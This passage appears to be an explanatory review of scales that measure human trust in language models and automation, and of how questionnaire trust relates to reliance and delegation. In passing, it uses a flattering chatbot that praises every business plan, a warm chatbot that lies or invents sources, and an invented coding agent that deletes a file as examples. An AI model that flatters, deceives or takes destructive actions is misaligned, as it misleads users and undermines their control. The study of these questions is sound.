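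In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) retested the scale on 403 American adults surveyed in April 2026. Participants read a paragraph about a new language model and rated the model from 1 to 7 before talking to it. In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. Three factors fitted barely better than two, with comparative fit indices of 0.957 and 0.955, so the researchers kept benevolence and integrity merged.

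The fit of the two-factor model was still mixed, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.106. After the researchers allowed for the similar wording of two benevolence items, about caring for people's well-being and being sincerely concerned with users' problems, the error fell to 0.076 and the comparative fit index rose to 0.978. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for human-like trust and 0.95 for functionality trust.

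Benevolence and integrity may have merged because participants knew so little about the model. The paragraph they read described its uses and country of origin, which gave them no basis for judging the two qualities separately. People with more experience might easily tell them apart. For example, they may find a chatbot that praises every business plan kind but not honest.

### Closeness to a language model and reliance on it

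De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, started from McAllister's distinction between affective and cognitive trust. They wrote eight items and first tested them on GPT-4, which generated 800 sets of answers in the role of fictional Americans. In mid-2024 they surveyed 1,000 real Americans. They ran factor analyses on the 521 respondents who had ever used a language model, 260 for the exploratory analysis and 261 for the confirmatory one, and kept six of the eight items.

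| Closeness | Reliance |
|---|---|
| Feeling dismay if interactions with the model suddenly stopped | Relying on the model not to make one's job harder by careless work |
| Expecting a constructive and caring response to worries about well-being | "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" |
| Investing plenty of time in improving prompts | Trusting language models more than other people |

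The two-factor model fitted the second half very well, with a comparative fit index of 0.995 and an error of approximation of 0.046. But the factors correlated at 0.94, so they shared about 88 percent of their variation. In the first half, two of the criteria for choosing the number of factors had indicated a single factor, while two others had indicated a pair. De Duro and colleagues kept two factors mainly because theory predicted them. They also point out that cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's thinking, correlated significantly with reliance but not with closeness. The correlation with reliance was only 0.07, though, and they didn't test whether it differed from the correlation with closeness.

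Some of the items are doubtful signs of trust. People may spend a long time on a prompt because they distrust the model's first answer. Agreeing with the item about keeping the last word raises the score, even though that is a form of caution. De Duro and colleagues suspect that respondents reacted to this item's opening words about trusting the results and paid less attention to the rest. They also removed the only item about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because it was related about equally to both factors. The final scale therefore has no direct question about whether what the model writes is true.

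The scale also partly measures use. Users scored 14.55 out of 30 on average, while people who had never used a language model scored 7.42, barely above the minimum of 6. De Duro and colleagues interpret this as lower trust among non-users, but someone who has never used a chatbot can't have spent time on prompts and would be unlikely to miss one. Heavy use would raise scores on several items in both factors, which could explain part of the 0.94.

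### Choosing between opposite adjectives

*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* uses a semantic differential scale, in which respondents mark a point between two opposite words, such as "incompetent" and "competent", rather than rating their agreement with statements. This keeps a general tendency to agree from affecting the scores.

The researchers collected 33 pairs from earlier work on cognitive and affective trust. They then had 151 people each read two short scenarios about a human or AI agent that diagnosed illness, drove a taxi, coached exercise or taught. Exploratory analysis gave two factors that correlated at 0.78. The researchers removed six pairs that didn't clearly belong to one factor, which left 18 cognitive pairs (alpha = 0.98) and 9 affective pairs (alpha = 0.96).

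The cognitive pairs include "honest" and "fair", alongside "reliable" and "competent". The affective pairs include "empathetic", "caring", "patient" and "cordial". The researchers removed "sincere", "benevolent" and "well-intentioned", among other words. The affective score is therefore closer to a measure of warmth than of relation-based trust, and a chatbot that seems warm but lies could score well on it.

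The evidence of fit is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a confirmatory analysis with excellent fit by one method of estimation and mixed fit by another (comparative fit index 0.920, error of approximation 0.082). They present it as part of a second study, with 88 responses from 44 people. The analysis has 494 degrees of freedom, the number of variances and correlations left over after fitting the model. For two correlated factors and *k* items, this number is

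*k*(*k* + 1) / 2 − (2*k* + 1)

which gives 494 for the original 33 pairs but 323 for the final 27. The reported error of approximation also implies about 300 responses, close to the 302 in the first study. The researchers therefore seem to have analysed the original pairs and data again, in which case this was not an independent test of the finished scale.

Another of their experiments shows why separate scores can be useful. They gave 168 people conversations in which an AI assistant's replies were high or low in cognitive and affective qualities. Warmth raised general trust considerably when the cognitive qualities were low, but made little difference when they were high. The pattern was similar for Manor's robotic dog, whose attentiveness mattered more when it had done its job badly.

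### A scale for medical AI

*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents a 16-item scale for people without expertise in AI. It has eight subscales of two items each: understandability, technical competence, reliability, helpfulness, personal attachment, user autonomy, faith and institutional credibility. Three hundred people watched a short video of a health app, such as one that checks for skin cancer, and rated it from 1 to 7. The eight-factor model fitted the data well, with a comparative fit index of 0.987 and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.046.

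Larasati and colleagues replaced benevolence with helpfulness because technology has no intentions. Much of the remaining relation-based trust is trust in the institution behind the app, which came up in their focus group. Some items also combine two claims. For example, one item says that the app suits the user and that they would feel a loss without it, so a user who likes the app but wouldn't miss it has no good answer.

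### Could a general good impression explain the correlations?

Most of these scales, like the MDMT, have performance and relational factors, but depending on the scale, the relational factor may be warmth, attachment, good intentions or a mixture. The placement of honesty varies the most. The adjective scale groups it with competence, and the Human-AI Trust Scale groups deception with risk. A researcher who wants to know whether users think a chatbot lies should therefore check the individual items rather than rely on subscale names.

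The factors also correlate. One possible explanation is that people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything without considering each quality. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a way to test this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*. In July 2026, they showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant performed one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Participants then rated its ability, integrity, benevolence, apparent intelligence and anthropomorphism (how much it seemed like a person). A model that treated these five ratings and the perceived number of functions as six separate factors fitted well (comparative fit index 0.968, root mean square error of approximation 0.056).

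| Source | Performance factor | Relational factor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Duro and colleagues | Reliance | Closeness | 0.94 |
| *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | 0.78 |
| Sun and colleagues | Competence trust | Affective trust | 0.59 |
| Sun and colleagues | Competence trust | Benevolence and integrity | 0.66 |
| Mao and colleagues | Ability | Benevolence | 0.51 |
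| Mao and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | 0.67 |

Some of the spread in the last column comes from the studies' designs. The adjective scale's scenarios described agents as highly trustworthy or untrustworthy, which pushes all ratings up or down together. The Reddit users all saw much the same assistant, so their correlations mostly reflect differences between people.

If a general impression were the only thing connecting Mao's ratings, the correlations would have to keep certain proportions. Anthropomorphism would favour benevolence over ability by the same ratio as integrity does:

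*r*(anthropomorphism, benevolence) / *r*(anthropomorphism, ability) = *r*(integrity, benevolence) / *r*(integrity, ability)

The right-hand side is 0.617 / 0.670, or 0.92, and the left-hand side is 0.479 / 0.271, or 1.77. If a single impression explained the ratings, the correlation between anthropomorphism and benevolence would be about 0.25, but it is 0.479, nearly twice that. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues found that, with perceived intelligence held constant, anthropomorphism was still associated with benevolence (0.335 in standardised units) but not reliably with integrity (0.071) or ability (0.015).

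A general impression could still account for much of the correlation between ability and integrity, although the test rules it out as the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues name unmeasured general evaluations as a limitation, and they measured anthropomorphism but didn't vary it. The items also overlap. One anthropomorphism item is the statement that the assistant has its own intentions, and one benevolence item is the statement that it has the user's best interests in mind. A person who thinks software can't intend anything would reject both, whatever they thought of this assistant.

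Liu and colleagues studied the same question experimentally by telling some participants that the new model was American and others that it was Chinese. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust slightly (*d* = 0.26) but left functionality trust unchanged (*p* = .976). If the label had simply made people like the model less, both scores should have fallen.

Users' judgements about one kind of trust can still affect the other. In the study with 44 people, a warmer reply to a lonely user raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and cognitive trust by 0.80. This may not be just a halo effect, because comforting the user was the assistant's task, and a cold reply did it badly. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a source gives its user a reason to doubt both its competence and its honesty.

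Two scores are worth reporting when the factors correlate at around 0.6, but at 0.94, as in the scale by De Duro and colleagues, a single total would lose very little information.

### Agents that act for the user

None of the scales covered here has a validation study on software agents that act for the user, for example by editing files, sending messages or spending money. The closest case is the self-driving taxi in the adjective study, which participants only read about.

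This is a serious gap, because believing what a system writes is different from letting it act. Someone may accept a chatbot's advice on how to answer an angry customer but not want it to send the reply. A scale for agents would need items on whether the agent stays within its instructions, asks before doing something it can't undo, and reports truthfully what it has done. A few existing items come close, such as Sun and colleagues' question about whether the AI would knowingly hurt the user's organisation, and Larasati and colleagues' about whether users feel in control of the system's functions. Researchers could start from these, but would have to test the new scale on people whose agents can do real damage.

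## How far questionnaires and behaviour agree

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists 30 ways of measuring trust in automated systems. Just over half are self-reports, and the rest use behaviour or bodily signals such as eye movements. The most common measure, however, is a question that researchers wrote for their own study, usually a single item such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" The review suggests that some researchers don't know the existing scales and that others find them unsuitable. Many of these questions closely resemble an item that Lee and Moray had used earlier, so the wording may be sound. But few researchers test their own questions, and scores from differently worded questions are hard to compare.

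In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), De Souza, Sousa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 34 articles about trust in robots.

| How the article measured trust | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Custom questions | 9 | 26.5% |
| Several methods combined | 8 | 23.5% |
| A validated scale | 7 | 20.6% |
| Other self-reports, such as interviews | 3 | 8.8% |
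| Not applicable (literature reviews) | 7 | 20.6% |

Excluding the literature reviews, a third of the articles used custom questions. Ten of the 34 articles didn't define trust. Under this classification, only the eight articles that combined methods could have compared what people said with what they did, and at least one of those paired its questionnaire with interviews rather than a measure of behaviour.

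### Handing over a drone

Xie, Bodala and colleagues made this comparison in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019). They asked 400 people online whether they would let a simulated drone choose where to fly or spend points to steer it themselves. Half believed the drone was autonomous and half believed another player was steering it, but the same software made the choices in both cases.

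Every participant began with five rounds of searching for targets and saw the result of each. Some had a capable drone, which succeeded 83 percent of the time in rain, and others had a poor one, which always failed in rain. The drones also differed in how much risk they took. Some went where there were more targets even if the weather was bad, and others went to the safer place.

Participants then made decisions about two new tasks without seeing any results. Mapping required the same ability as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but the choice was between accuracy and coverage instead of risk and safety. Firefighting required a new skill but again involved risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of the drone's capability changed less from searching to mapping (0.14) than from searching to firefighting (0.17). Ratings of its intention, meaning what it seemed to be aiming for, changed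 more for mapping (0.22) than for firefighting (0.16). These differences are small but significant, and suggest that people carried the two beliefs over to new tasks separately. The overall trust rating showed no such difference.

To see what predicted delegation, Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as a model's fit improves and rises with each extra term. A lower AIC is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the model with the lower value. In the table, "remaining trust" is the part of the trust rating that capability and intention didn't explain.

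| Model of the decision to delegate | AIC above the best model |
|---|---|
| Capability, intention, remaining trust and the participant's own preference | 0 |
| Without remaining trust | 37.4 |
| Without capability | 39.3 |
| Trust rating only | 82.0 |
| Without intention | 83.6 |

The trust rating alone predicted decisions much less well than the full model. The comparison slightly favours the full model, which also included the option the participant would have chosen. But leaving intention out of the full model worsened predictions as much as using trust alone. Much of the full model's advantage therefore seems to come from including whether the drone's apparent aims matched the participant's.

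In the model, when a participant who prefers the safe option rates the drone's appetite for risk 40 points higher out of 100, the odds of delegating fall by about half. For a participant who prefers the risky option, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Two people can therefore give a drone the same rating but make opposite decisions about delegating to it.

The overall rating still contributed something, since removing the remaining trust made the full model clearly worse. "Intention" here means only whether participants thought the drone preferred risk or accuracy, not whether they thought it was honest, so the result is about shared goals and can't show how much sincerity matters to delegation.

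Participants who thought they were working with a person reported significantly more trust on the questionnaire than those who thought they were working with a robot (*p* = .01), but they didn't delegate significantly more often (*p* = .32). A researcher's conclusion about whether people trust a human partner more would therefore have depended on which measure they used.

### Three measures and three rankings

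Even two questionnaires about the same partner can disagree. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023), 100 people worked online with a fictitious partner described as an AI, a robot or a human. The task was to name the emotion on a photographed face. In each of 40 rounds, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant either let it answer or answered instead.

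Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 repeatedly during the task. Afterwards they rated the partner from 0 to 7 on the MDMT's eight reliability and competence words. The averages below exclude 11 people who never chose the partner.

| Partner | Share of rounds given to the partner | Trust rating during the task | MDMT after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 19% | 3.72 | 3.57 |
| Robot | 28% | 3.30 | 3.87 |
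| Human | 22% | 3.66 | 3.31 |

People relied most on the robot, and it scored highest on the MDMT, but it had the lowest trust rating. The AI had the highest trust rating, yet people relied on it least. Each group had only about 30 people and their answers varied widely, so some of these rankings could be due to chance.

The two questionnaires also correlated surprisingly weakly with each other. Across individuals, the correlation between the trust rating and the MDMT was 0.40 for the robot, but −0.11 for the AI and −0.16 for the human. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that long waits seemed intolerable from an AI and unnatural from a human, so some people marked these partners down sharply at the end. Another possible explanation is that the MDMT ratings were little more than guesses, because participants never saw the partner's answers and had almost no evidence about its competence. In a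 second experiment, in which 17 students sat opposite a real robot, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.64.

Trust and reliance agreed much better when the researchers compared waiting times instead of partners. Both fell as the wait grew, with standardised effects of −0.73 on trust and −0.72 on reliance. These figures come from group averages, which smooth out individual differences. The effects were weaker with the real robot (−0.26 on trust and −0.39 on reliance). People may also have answered for themselves after hearing "20 seconds" just because they didn't want to wait.

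### The correlation between trust and reliance

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance on automation, which included both using a system and agreeing with its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in reliance. This is equivalent to a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.33, usually considered small. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and both extremes came from the early milk plant experiments. Several of the correlations came from the same participants, so together they provide weaker evidence than 25 independent results would.

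The link with intentions is far closer, as in the studies by McGrath and colleagues, but there both measures were questionnaire answers.

Trust may be more closely related to how much people check a machine. Patton found an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring, or −0.31 after excluding a study in which people had to click for extra information instead of glancing at a display. The −0.31 figure comes from two studies with 41 people in total.

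These correlations compare different people, so they don't measure how a machine affects a typical user. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also covers experiments that varied a machine's reliability. Trust and reliance both rose as reliability improved, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A designer who went by the ratings alone would therefore overestimate the change in how people use the system.

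Behaviour can also differ when trust ratings don't. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent during the task for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. The groups' trust ratings didn't differ at any stage, but their dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability. If dependence means agreeing with the aid, it would rise somewhat with reliability even if people ignored the aid, because a more accurate aid more often gives the answer they have already reached.

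### Why the measures disagree

Sometimes the questionnaire and the behaviour concern different kinds of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with more performance-based trust looked at the automation less often. It found no such relationship for trust in the automation's process or purpose. This is plausible because checking a machine is a way to catch its errors and reveals little about why somebody built it. A total score that mixed all three kinds of trust would have shown a weaker relationship than the performance items alone.

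In Heron and Lau's pilot study with a talking robot, trust scores were not significantly related to how many puzzles people solved, but they correlated with how often the robot expressed empathy (0.53 on the industrial scale and 0.65 on the TPS-HRI). The researchers tested many correlations in a small sample, so these figures may be too high. If they are roughly right, someone who used puzzle results to check the trust scores would have wrongly concluded that the scores were meaningless.

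A general question also predicts a specific act poorly, because people may answer it with a different task in mind. Even a single situation may include several acts that could be used to measure trust. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) points out that when a car both drives itself and watches the road, relying on it means leaving the automation on and also monitoring the road less. A driver who leaves it on but never looks away shows high trust by one measure and low trust by the other. It helps to ask about the act the experiment records, with a question such as "Would you read a message while the car drives on this road?"

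In some experiments, behaviour varies too little to correlate with anything. All 26 people in the main experiment in the smoke-filled building followed the robot, so no questionnaire could have predicted who would follow it. A single decision is also a noisy measure, because the same person might decide differently on another day. Random error in either measure reduces the correlation that researchers observe:

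observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a single decision has a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.31. Recording 20 decisions instead of one would bring it closer to 0.6.

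As in the milk plant, self-confidence can change behaviour while trust stays the same, and so can effort. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under a heavier workload looked at an automated task less but also reported less trust in the automation, so it would have been wrong to read fewer glances as a sign of more trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, some experimenters add a penalty, such as a 30-second delay, each time a participant verifies the machine's work. The penalty may lead people to accept answers that they would otherwise have checked.

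Finally, researchers often ask about trust after the task. By then, participants may have forgotten how they felt when they made their decisions, which weakens the correlation between reported trust and behaviour. They may also infer how much they trusted the machine from what they did, as Wagner and colleagues suspected of the people who followed the robot. This strengthens the correlation without making either measure more accurate.

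### Two accurate measures that hardly correlate

A low correlation doesn't show that either measure is wrong. In this invented example, six people use a coding agent and rate their trust in it and their confidence in their own coding from 1 to 10. Their ratings are perfectly accurate. Each person delegates 50 percent of their tasks when the two ratings are equal, 10 percentage points more for each point by which trust is higher, and 10 fewer for each point by which it is lower. The agent then deletes a file, and everyone's trust drops by two points.

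| Person | Trust before | Self-confidence | Delegated before | Trust after | Delegated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1 | 40% |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| Dan | 5 | 3 | 70% | 3 | 50% |
| Eva | 6 | 8 | 30% | 4 | 10% |
| Finn | 7 | 5 | 70% | 5 | 50% |
| Grace | 8 | 7 | 60% | 6 | 40% |

Before the deletion, trust and delegation correlate at only 0.16 across the six people, close to Patton's average. Ben trusts the agent least, but he has little confidence in his own code, so he delegates as much as Grace, who trusts it most. Yet trust directly affects how much each person delegates, and a two-point fall in trust lowers everyone's delegation by 20 percentage points.

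The correlation across people shows whether more trusting people delegate more, but not whether a person will delegate less after losing trust, which is usually what a designer wants to know. To find that out, researchers have to measure the same people at least twice. They should also measure self-confidence, which in this example would turn a very poor prediction of delegation into a perfect one.

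A correlation of 0.16 in real data is harder to interpret, because a questionnaire that doesn't measure trust could produce the same figure. That explanation is less likely if both questionnaire scores and behaviour change when the machine gets better or worse, as they did in the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed.

### Following trust over time

Trust can change a great deal before the final questionnaire. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Trust in Automation Scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A single questionnaire would have understated their eventual trust if given after the first drive, or failed to show how quickly it developed if given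 after the tenth. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual but tended to forget those they never met on the road, so their stable scores don't prove that they had learned the limits.

The simplest way to follow such changes is to repeat one short question after each task or event. This shows whether trust fell after a particular failure and how long it took to recover. An even shorter option is to have people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. This hardly interrupts the task, but it doesn't record the size of each change. Someone whose trust collapses once and then recovers slightly three times gives one "down" and three "ups", which looks like a net gain.

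For a continuous rating, participants move a slider whenever their trust changes, and a computer records the slider's position. This can capture brief doubts that scheduled questions would miss, such as when a car brakes late but stops in time. However, participants must notice that their trust has changed and have a hand free. Eye tracking avoids both problems by recording how often people look at the automation, though they may look out of curiosity just as easily as doubt.

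Researchers can summarise repeated ratings as the area under the trust curve. They plot each rating against time, join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. For each interval, the area is

length of the interval × (rating at the start + rating at the end) / 2

Here are three invented users who rate an agent from 0 to 10 every ten minutes.

| User | 0 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | Area | Area / 40 |
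|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 245 | 6.1 |
| Jo | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 135 | 3.4 |
| Lena | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 245 | 6.1 |

Ivan's averages for the four ten-minute intervals are 7, 8, 5.5 and 4. Their sum, 24.5, multiplied by ten minutes gives an area of 245. Dividing that by the session's 40 minutes converts it to an average on the original scale, so researchers can compare sessions of different lengths.

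A single question at the end would give Ivan and Jo the same score of 5, although Ivan trusted the agent much more for most of the session. The area distinguishes Ivan from Jo but gives Ivan and Lena the same score, although his trust dropped by five points between the third and fourth ratings and hers never fell by more than one. Researchers who care about failures should therefore report the largest drop and the time to recovery as well as the area.

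*Measurement of Trust in Automation* also recommends comparing the curve with the machine's reliability over time. Both must be in the same unit, such as the percentages used by the TPS-HRI. Suppose an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time throughout a session, and a user expects 90 percent in the first half and 50 percent in the second. The user's expectation is right on average, but it is 20 points too high in the first half and 20 points too low in the second. Adding up the gaps while ignoring their signs reveals the error.

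### How repeated questions change the answers

Repeatedly asking people how much they trust a machine can change that trust. Each question interrupts the task and reminds them that the machine might fail, so they may watch it more closely. People who remember their last answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide small changes. In the drone experiment, participants had to predict whether the drone would succeed just before they decided whether to delegate. Making the prediction may have led them to weigh the drone's capability more carefully, and so made capability a better predictor of their decisions.

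Longer questionnaires place a greater burden on participants. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites a study in which repeating a six-item questionnaire on mental workload raised that workload by 18 percent, while a single item measured it just as well. Researchers haven't thoroughly compared single trust items with full scales in this way. Until they do, it seems sensible to repeat one item from a validated scale and give the full scale once, at the end.

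Behavioural records such as Claude Code's approval and interruption rates can be collected without asking questions that might change people's trust. When researchers need ratings, they can measure the effect of asking by randomly assigning people to answer after every task, after every tenth task or only at the end. If the groups differ in their final trust or in how often they take over from the agent, the questions have changed what the researchers were trying to measure.
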